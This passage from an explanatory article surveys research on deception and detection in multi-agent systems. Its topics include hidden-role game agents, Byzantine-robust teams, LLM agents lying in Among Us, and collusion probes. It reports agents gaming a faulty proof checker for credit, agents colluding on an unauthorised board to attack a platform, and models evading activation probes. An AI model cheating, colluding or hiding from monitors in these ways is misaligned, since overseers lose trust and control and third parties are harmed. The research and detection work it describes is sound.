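Loyal players sometimes have to hide something too. Merlin, like the intruder who knew which office held the secrets, can reveal his knowledge by using it. In one recorded game, Merlin voted against teams that contained no spies to seem ignorant, and the loyal side won. In another, a human Merlin openly proposed teams without spies. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, playing as the Assassin, identified him and won the game for the spies.

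*Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later reported exact solutions to several versions of Avalon with up to six players. Language models have since made it possible to use what players say as well. The system in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) infers roles from actions and dialogue. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), an Assassin trained only on wins and losses learned to identify Merlin.

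### Paying an agent to mislead

DeepRole received no reward for deception itself. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) added a reward for deception in a game called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers have to drag a general to the edge of a map, while one red soldier tries to find and kill him. One green soldier only wants to cut down trees. Soldiers see just a few tiles around them, and only the red soldier can see which team each of the others is on.

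The red soldier's extra reward for an action is:

reward = −log [P(action | true role) / P(action | observer's current belief)]

The denominator is the action's average probability over all three roles, weighted by the observer's belief. By Bayes' rule, the fraction equals the observer's new belief in the true role divided by its old belief. For example, suppose a blue observer bases its belief on team sizes and gives a soldier a 20 per cent chance of being red, 20 per cent of being green and 60 per cent of being blue. The action probabilities in the table are invented.

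| Red soldier's action | Probability if red | If green | If blue | Observer's new belief that the soldier is red | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to a tree | 10% | 70% | 10% | 9% | +0.79 |
| Fires a shot | 50% | 5% | 5% | 71% | −1.27 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 is enough for the sneaky seller, but this reward is positive only if the agent looks less like its true type than it did before. The reward is zero when the observer already knows the agent's role, so the agent has no reason to keep deceiving that observer.

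The agent must also consider what the observer thinks the agent has seen. A red soldier that shoots towards the general reveals its role if the observer knows that the general is there and that the soldier can see him. If the observer doesn't know the general is there, the same shot may reveal little. Aitchison and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict how each observer would expect the agent to act in each role. The method assumes that observers update by Bayes' rule and know how each role behaves, and that nobody needs to reason more than two levels deep. It also requires the other agents' real predictions as training data, which a spy would not normally have.

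The researchers trained four sets of agents with the reward and four without. Blue soldiers gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when the red soldier was rewarded for deceiving them and 0.707 when it was not. This difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain it. By direct calculation, a blue soldier who relied only on the number of players on each team would score about 0.45. This is the geometric mean, the kind of average the researchers used, if the soldier knows its own role and assigns the others probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Aitchison and colleagues give a higher benchmark of 0.659, which would mean that watching a deceptive opponent was worse than not watching at all.

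Deception raised the red soldier's score slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10. If no games had timed out, these scores would correspond to winning about 6 per cent of games without deception and 14 per cent with it.

Red soldiers did not learn to hide their role without the extra reward, but green soldiers learned to hide theirs without being rewarded for it. The researchers suspect that red soldiers were imitating green ones, so blue soldiers became hostile to anyone who looked green. An honest seller could have the same problem if buyers learned to distrust new shops that sell phone cases.

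*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) no longer rewards deception for its own sake. The agent learns how useful each combination of observers' beliefs is for its task, then favours actions that should lead to useful beliefs several steps later. It can therefore hide its role from opponents and reveal it to allies. Sane and colleagues report that this method outperformed the earlier deception reward in hidden-role games, with the largest gains where players had both allies and opponents. The method still assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

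### Training both sides together

In Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' *Hidden Agenda* (2022), four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while an impostor tries to freeze them one by one. Whenever a crewmate witnesses an attack from a safe distance, or 200 steps pass without a vote, the players vote on whom to jail. They can't talk, but they see each other's votes and can change their own during the 25 steps of voting.

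The researchers gave the crewmates the extra training task of predicting every player's role, and supplied the correct answers. They also used the players' true roles and distances to judge how well each agent was doing. The agents had neither kind of help after training.

| Outcome that came to dominate | Runs with role information in training | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor freezes the crew | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
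| Crew votes out the impostor | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Crew collects enough fuel | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the runs that the crew came to dominate, crewmates learned early in training to identify the impostor. Once one side was winning quickly, the other had too few chances to learn a counter-strategy. The results therefore show how training tends to turn out, and the same two sides might reach a different balance if training were restarted.

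Crewmates who won by collecting fuel often worked in pairs, so one could witness an attack on the other, and voted the same way as their partners. They still made mistakes. In one game, the group voted out a crewmate whom the impostor had tried and failed to freeze. After another failed attack, the new target kept voting against the impostor until the others agreed.

The same agent played the impostor throughout each training run, so the crew may have learned that agent's habits rather than how impostors behave in general. Kopparapu and colleagues acknowledge that the impostor had to make its quirks resemble those of the crew. Testing the crew against an impostor from a different run would show whether their skill extends to unfamiliar impostors.

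### When a teammate may be hostile

Members of a cooperative team normally share a goal, but one may break down or come under an attacker's control. Engineers call this a Byzantine failure when the member can keep acting in arbitrary, misleading ways. The anomaly detectors described earlier flag such a member but leave the response to others. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train agents to respond themselves as evidence grows that a teammate has failed or been compromised.

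One approach uses Harsanyi's lottery, in which chance gives every agent a type, θ, at the start of each episode. The type is 0 if the agent is cooperative and 1 if it is hostile. At most one agent is hostile, and its type stays the same for the whole episode. An adversary that tries to minimise the team's reward chooses the hostile agent's actions. Each cooperative agent chooses its next action based on what it has observed and its belief about who is hostile.

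Li and colleagues compare two ways to choose a policy π. V is the team's expected reward from that point on, and the adversary chooses its own policy, α, to make V as small as possible:

ex ante: maximise over π: Σ P(θ) × min over α of V(π, α, θ)

ex interim: maximise over π: Σ P(θ | history) × min over α of V(π, α, θ)

The ex ante policy gives each type its original probability throughout the episode, while the ex interim policy uses the updated belief. In equilibrium, given its belief, no cooperative agent can do better by changing its policy, and the adversary cannot do more harm by changing its own. The equilibrium may require random choices.

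In a simplified version of one of their test games, two agents play 100 rounds and earn a point whenever they choose the same action. An agent that always chooses A earns 100 points with an ally that does the same, but none with a hostile partner that always chooses B. An agent that chooses at random averages 50 points with any partner, so it is safe but earns only half of what it could with an ally. A third agent chooses A until its partner first chooses B, and at random after that. It earns 100 points with the ally and averages 49.5 with a partner that chooses B from the start, which is half a point less than it would average by choosing at random throughout.

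The attacker has no reason to wait in this game, because every round is worth the same. If the last round were worth 100 points, a sneaky partner would choose A until then and switch to B. The trusting agent would earn 99 points, slightly less than the 99.5 it would average by choosing at random throughout. If it instead trusted its partner for 99 rounds and chose at random in the last one, it would average 149 points with either an ally or the sneaky partner.

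Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy eventually does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary. The proof assumes beliefs converge to the true types. A sneaky agent can delay convergence for as long as it behaves exactly like an ally, so we learn little from the proof about the loss from its first betrayal.

### How much the belief helps

An agent would need to know its teammates' policies to calculate exactly how likely each one is to be hostile. Li and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate this from the agent's own history, using the teammates' true types as labels. Half of the training episodes had no hostile agent, and the other half had one, chosen at random.

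The method was tested on the matching game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft II battle. After training, the team's policy was fixed and a new adversary was trained to do as much damage as possible through each agent in turn. In all three games, the team scored close to the maximum possible under attack, and about as well as a team that knew every agent's true type. When no agent was hostile, the team cooperated about as well as teams trained without protection.

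The comparison methods included M3DDPG, an older method that trains each agent as if all the others might act against it, and an ex ante version without the belief network. Both did worse than the new method under the strongest attack. Averaged over several kinds of attack, including random actions and false observations, the new method scored 5.8 per cent more than the comparison methods in the matching game, 5.9 per cent more in food-gathering and 25.5 per cent more in StarCraft.

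In StarCraft, a hostile soldier lured two M3DDPG agents away from the battle by walking off, leaving one teammate to face three enemies. In the ex ante team, two injured soldiers mistook a hostile teammate's advance for help and retreated, which exposed a weaker ally. Agents with the belief network kept focusing their fire on one enemy at a time, while a healthy soldier shielded the injured ones.

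These tests limited what a traitor could do. The hostile soldier could not shoot its own side, and its three teammates faced only three enemies, so they could do well by ignoring it. In the food-gathering task, the researchers switched off collisions so that the hostile agent could not block the others. The advantage might be smaller in a team that needed the suspect's help to succeed.

### An attacker who does nothing yet

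The agents in Li and colleagues' study trained with the correct answers and a known probability of attack. Sun and Wang (2026) provide neither in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. A fixed but unknown group of agents may replace its part of the team's plan after seeing it. The team sees its own plan, the reward and the resulting state, but not which actions the agents took.

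Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can always learn from such evidence how to protect the team against the worst attack. In an invented example, a warehouse team earns 1 a day if it relies on a particular robot and 0.5 if it works without it. The robot is under hostile control but has behaved perfectly so far. If the most it can do is reduce the day's earnings to 0.8, the team is safer relying on it, but if it can reduce them to zero, the team is safer working without it. The team's records are identical in both cases, so however long it watches, it can't tell which choice is safer.

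The learning method never tries to identify the hostile agents, but it can still guarantee a level of average reward for the team. Under certain technical assumptions, the team's average reward over K episodes falls short of the best guaranteed value by at most an amount proportional to 1/√K, however the attackers behave. In the warehouse, the team can rely on the robot until it causes trouble and still average well over 0.5 a day. The robot can still ruin a single day, because the bound applies only to the average.

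## Finding the hostile member in teams of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents leaves a written record of most of its members' messages, whereas Sun and Wang's team could not see what its members did. Each agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions and messages, then chooses what to write or which tool to use. An observer can read the conversation or have another model read it, but three features of these teams make the record less useful than it seems.

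An agent can write persuasive messages with almost no effort. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which compares test beds for deceptive agents, cites O'Gara's 2023 study of the hidden-role game Hoodwinked. Stronger models deceived better in that game mainly because they argued more persuasively, while their actions changed less. An observer who ignored the messages, as DeepRole did, would avoid being persuaded by them but would also miss any information the honest players shared.

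Agents may also run on the same model, in which case they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one teammate in a hundred is hostile, and a reviewer judges both hostile and harmless teammates correctly 80 per cent of the time. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three independent accusations multiply the odds that the accused is hostile by 64, which raises the probability from 1 per cent to 39 per cent. If the three reviewers are copies that always agree, the second and third accusations add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 4 per cent.

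Finally, an agent with a good record can turn hostile, like a hacked program, if it obeys a hostile instruction from outside. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of files. The eleven cases it describes include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often.

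A developer can't rule out such problems by testing each agent alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, says that agents work together well when they treat each other as tools, but struggle when they must treat each other as peers with their own goals.

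### Deceiving and detecting in Among Us

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested language models on a text version of the game of the same name. Five crewmates carry out tasks while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. When somebody reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by outnumbering the crew or by lasting 50 steps.

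The researchers gave the models the rules but no advice on how to deceive. The impostors came up with their own lies and sometimes told the truth to gain trust, as an agent hiding hostile intentions would.

Each model received one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate, calculated by the Elo method that chess players use. If an impostor has rating I and the crewmates' average rating is C, its expected chance of winning is:

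E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − I)/400))

After the game, its rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 against a crew that averages 1500 should win 64 per cent of the time. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it does not.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had much higher ratings as impostors than the others. As crewmates, they were no better than smaller and simpler models. In separate games between two models, the larger one won more often as an impostor and the smaller one as a crewmate.

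The researchers conclude that progress has favoured deception over detection, but the ratings exaggerate the difference. One of five crewmates has less influence on the result than one of two impostors, so its four teammates would hold down even an excellent detective's rating. The crew can also win by finishing its tasks, without identifying an impostor. Newer models have since replaced all 18.

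A 2025 study by Curvo of another game of hidden traitors, cited in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), found that skill at deceiving may grow faster than skill at detecting deception. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), cited in *Lies We Can See*, found that models playing Among Us mostly equivocate and seldom lie outright. This may be one reason detection is hard. A crewmate can sometimes disprove a lie, but an honest player might also give a vague answer, so vagueness is only weak evidence of hostility, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

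### A hundred agents and a faulty checker

Agents are more likely to catch a cheat when they can check its work. In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which press reports describe in some detail. The researchers set out to study how 100 agents would collaborate and had not planted a cheat.

The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their task was to prove 71 conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. Whenever an automatic checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and locked the problem, so only the first agent to solve it got credit. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt.

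The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* gives a timeline of the run, which began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent, prover-theta, then got stuck and found a weakness that made the checker accept worthless proofs. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found these proofs, worked out the trick and wrote it into their own notes. Others learned it from private messages. By 12:43 the agents had claimed all 34 remaining problems. They had solved about 0.65 problems a minute before 12:15 and claimed about 1.2 a minute afterwards, even though no agent had managed to solve the remaining problems honestly.

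Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports how the agents divided:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Followed the rules at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Noticed the cheating and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never learned of the trick |

The exploiters wanted credit and had no plan to harm anyone, so they were closer to the self-interested seller than to the fraudster. The converts changed their behaviour after seeing what others got away with. One of them decided that the warning about detection "now appears to be a bluff". Honesty also put them at a disadvantage, because cheats could lock a problem while an honest agent was still working on it.

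Nobody had instructed the whistleblowers to act. An agent called prover-beta lost a hard problem, looked up the winning proof in the library and saw that it was worthless. It warned three others privately, filed reports and stopped work until somebody restored the system's integrity. Another, prover-rho, built a test to confirm that the weakness was real, but chose not to exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents organised a boycott, or demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed technical fixes that would have made the checker compare what a proof established with what the problem required.

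None of this stopped the cheating. The whistleblowers could not remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. They sent their reports to a channel that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run ended. A warning could influence only agents that saw it and preferred not to cheat. Agents that stopped work in protest left more problems for the cheats. The lock also meant that a problem was already lost by the time anyone discovered its false proof.

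If the agents had been able to vote on penalties, a majority rule would probably have failed too, because only 24 of the 100 were objecting and most of the others knew nothing about it. A demonstration would have been a better basis for action because anyone could have repeated prover-rho's test. The organisers could then have paused the run after one confirmed report, however few agents supported it. Acting on complaints that nobody can check is more dangerous, because a hostile agent could make them to get honest teammates blocked.

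The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the accounts describe no comparison run in which agents could enforce the rules, so the case does not show how much enforcement would have helped. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) has a design better suited to such questions: it plants one cheat in networks of 256 agents and varies how the agents are connected and whether honest ones stay silent or post warnings.

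The DeepMind researchers argue against cutting off communication. The library and the messages spread the trick, but they also let the whistleblowers find it. The Indian Express reports that the researchers recommend channels that people can monitor and audit, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and rules that the agents help to make. They expect that fixing only the checker would lead to an endless contest with agents looking for the next weakness. They may be right in the long run, though a better checker would have stopped this trick.

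### Who talks to whom

Someone overseeing a large team could draw a graph with a point for each agent and a link for each message, then look for links that do not fit the task. In a team that writes software, for example, an agent that tests code might start messaging the one that controls payments. SentinelAgent, a system that He and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for anomalies in such a graph.

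A graph can also narrow the search for conspirators. A hundred agents can form about 10³⁰ groups, far too many to test one by one. Rose and colleagues count a group as colluding only if its members have communicated, directly or through others, so the observer can ignore any group that the graph does not connect. But if all the agents read the same public board, the graph connects them all, and the observer can't rule out any group.

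*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack among several copies of a model. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies were working together.

The observer can draw only the links she knows about. In the DeepMind case, a graph of messages would have missed agents that learned the trick from the library without writing to anybody. Agents may also open their own channels. In July 2026, OpenAI agents supposed to be isolated from one another attacked the software platform Hugging Face. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700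 had joined the attack. A graph of the permitted channels would have shown no links between these agents.

Links between agents can also suggest collusion where there is none. Two agents that talk and then behave alike may have found the same idea separately or started from the same instructions. Rose and colleagues would ideally call it collusion only if the agents would have behaved differently without the messages. To check this, the observer has to run the team again with the messages removed, which is possible in a simulation but seldom outside one.

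A trust score assigns a number to each link between agents. If agent A trusts B at 0.9 and B trusts C at 0.8, A might trust C at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Multiplying the scores limits the influence of agents many links away, but an agent that many others trust can still vouch for a bad one. In the DeepMind case, the checker was the widely trusted party. The agents trusted the proofs in the library because the checker had accepted them, so a single weakness in the checker affected every agent.

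Ratings based on the checker's verdicts would have made things worse. If the agents had used the beta rating, counting accepted proofs as good and rejected ones as bad, a cheat with five worthless proofs accepted would have been rated 6/7, or 0.86, while an honest agent that had failed five times on hard problems would have been rated 1/7, or 0.14. Because the system was recording its frauds as successes, the cheat would not have needed the reputation attacks that sellers use.

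Agents can also trust each other without good reason. Rose and colleagues reused a set-up by Shi and colleagues in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A fault cuts their messages short, so neither receives enough to check the other's work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. Rose and colleagues count these rounds as collusion, though they concede that some may only show poor judgement. A trust score based on such approvals would rise whether or not the work was good.

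### Looking inside the agents

The agents gave a reason that pointed to collusion in only 2 of those 229 rounds, so an observer reading their explanations would have found almost nothing. With some models, she can examine their activations instead, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It learns a direction d that separates, for example, honest from dishonest answers, and gives each agent a score:

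s = z · d

Here z is the agent's list of activations, and a high score means that they resemble those of the dishonest examples.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that a probe trained on other material detected lies in Among Us with an AUC of 0.94 and deception with an AUC of 0.99. The probe may have achieved the second figure by detecting the impostor role rather than any particular deception, since nearly all the deception came from impostors and the game tells each impostor its role.

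Rose and colleagues extended the method to groups with a benchmark called NARCBench. In its main scenarios, four agents discuss a decision and vote on it. In half the runs, two of them have agreed in private to push for the worse option and hide that they are working together. The researchers trained probes on these committees, then tested the probes on two kinds of new scenario without further training. One was a blackjack game in which a card-counting agent secretly informs a partner through ordinary conversation. The other was a mix of tasks, such as reviewing code, framing news stories and trading shares.

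A group needs a single score as well as one for each agent. One method takes the highest score in the group. Another, the deception split, subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two. The table shows both methods applied to invented scores.

| Team | Agents' scores | Highest score | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 3.0, 2.6, 0.2, −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| One unusual agent | 3.0, 0.2, 0.0, −0.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
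| Unfamiliar task that raises every score | 3.0, 2.8, 2.7, 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The observer can distinguish these teams by the split but not by the highest score. However, if all four agents were colluding, their scores might look like those in the last row, and the split would not reveal them. Using the split also means assuming that exactly two agents collude. The split is never negative, even in an honest team, because some agents always rank highest, so the observer has to set her threshold by looking at honest teams. Rose and colleagues argue that no single test is likely to be best in every case, and their results support this.

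In the blackjack game, models that read the conversation could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless the researchers showed them examples of the kind of code in use. A Claude Sonnet model that had seen examples from the committee scenarios caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. Cullen says in the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) that when the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every run, including the honest ones.

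The probes did much better. On each of four models whose internals researchers can inspect, the best method reached an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 in the blackjack game. These figures slightly overstate how well an observer would do, because the best method differed between models and she would have to choose one before seeing the results.

Performance was less consistent in the other new scenarios. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the colluding runs. That figure is imprecise because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have been a rate of nearly 3 per cent. If it is right and one team in a hundred colludes, 10,000 teams would produce 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones. For the agents that approved each other's work, the five methods had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. Nobody had told those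 agents to collude, unlike the agents the researchers used to train the probes.

Observing a team for longer might help. Rose and colleagues describe how to turn each round's score into a number that measures evidence of hostility, which an observer can multiply from round to round. If the numbers are calibrated so that their running product does not grow on average in an honest team, the observer can raise an alarm when the product reaches 100 and have at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however often she checks. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, about the same as the upper threshold in the earlier example of Wald's test. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method on a large scale.

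### What the probes respond to

In NARCBench, the colluders were the only agents instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman point out that a probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent intended to follow it. They built a larger set of committee discussions that included agents who refused the same instruction.

The NARCBench probe could not separate these refusers from the colluders (its AUC was 0.46, about the same as guessing). Another published method, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers when Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it. An observer using either method would accuse agents that had refused to collude.

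Mohsin and Rahman then trained two probes of their own. They trained the first on colluders, refusers and several kinds of honest agent, and the second only on agents that had received the same invitation and chosen for themselves whether to accept. The table shows how well each probe separated colluders from refusers, before and after the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input.

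| Probe trained on | AUC with the instruction present | AUC with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers and other honest agents | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Agents that chose to join against agents that chose not to | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The first probe relied mostly on the text of the instruction and a note telling refusers they had declined. The second seems to have found some trace of the decision itself, but it is a weak monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude, while the first caught 86 per cent. Removing the instruction also gives both probes an unfamiliar input, so part of the drop may be unrelated to what they had learned.

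Detection results also depend on when a discussion is scored. In NARCBench, committee discussions were scored after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checks whether anybody voted for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.99 at that point, but it is useless before the vote, when a warning could still change the result. The AUC of language models that read the conversation fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. These models often had nothing to find before the vote, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder had yet argued for the option in public.

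A monitor should also be able to identify the colluders without knowing how many there are. Mohsin and Rahman sort the agents by score and compare the top one with the rest, then the top two with the rest, and so on. This takes 99 comparisons for a hundred agents and gives the same answer as searching every possible group. Before the vote, the method identified the colluders almost perfectly, but it used scores from the first probe, so it was mostly identifying which agents had received the instruction.

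Mohsin and Rahman came closer to the problem of the sneaky agent by training a collusive goal into the model itself, so that no instruction mentioned it. Their probes separated these agents from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995. The probes still worked on messages written before any of the agents had publicly argued for the option. A probe might therefore expose a sneaky agent while the agent's visible behaviour still had a likelihood ratio of 1. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probes may have detected some other trace of the training rather than the goal.

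A determined deceiver may be able to hide from probes too. Mohsin and Rahman cite 2026 work by Haralambiev in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade them. They also cite Das and colleagues, who warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. The colluders still tended to score higher on the probe than honest agents, but fewer exceeded the researchers' preset threshold.

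Even a reliable probe would help only an observer with access to the model's activations. A company has this access to its own agents, and so does anyone who runs an open model. A buyer whose agent negotiates with a stranger's agent sees only the messages, and the stranger has little reason to share the activations.
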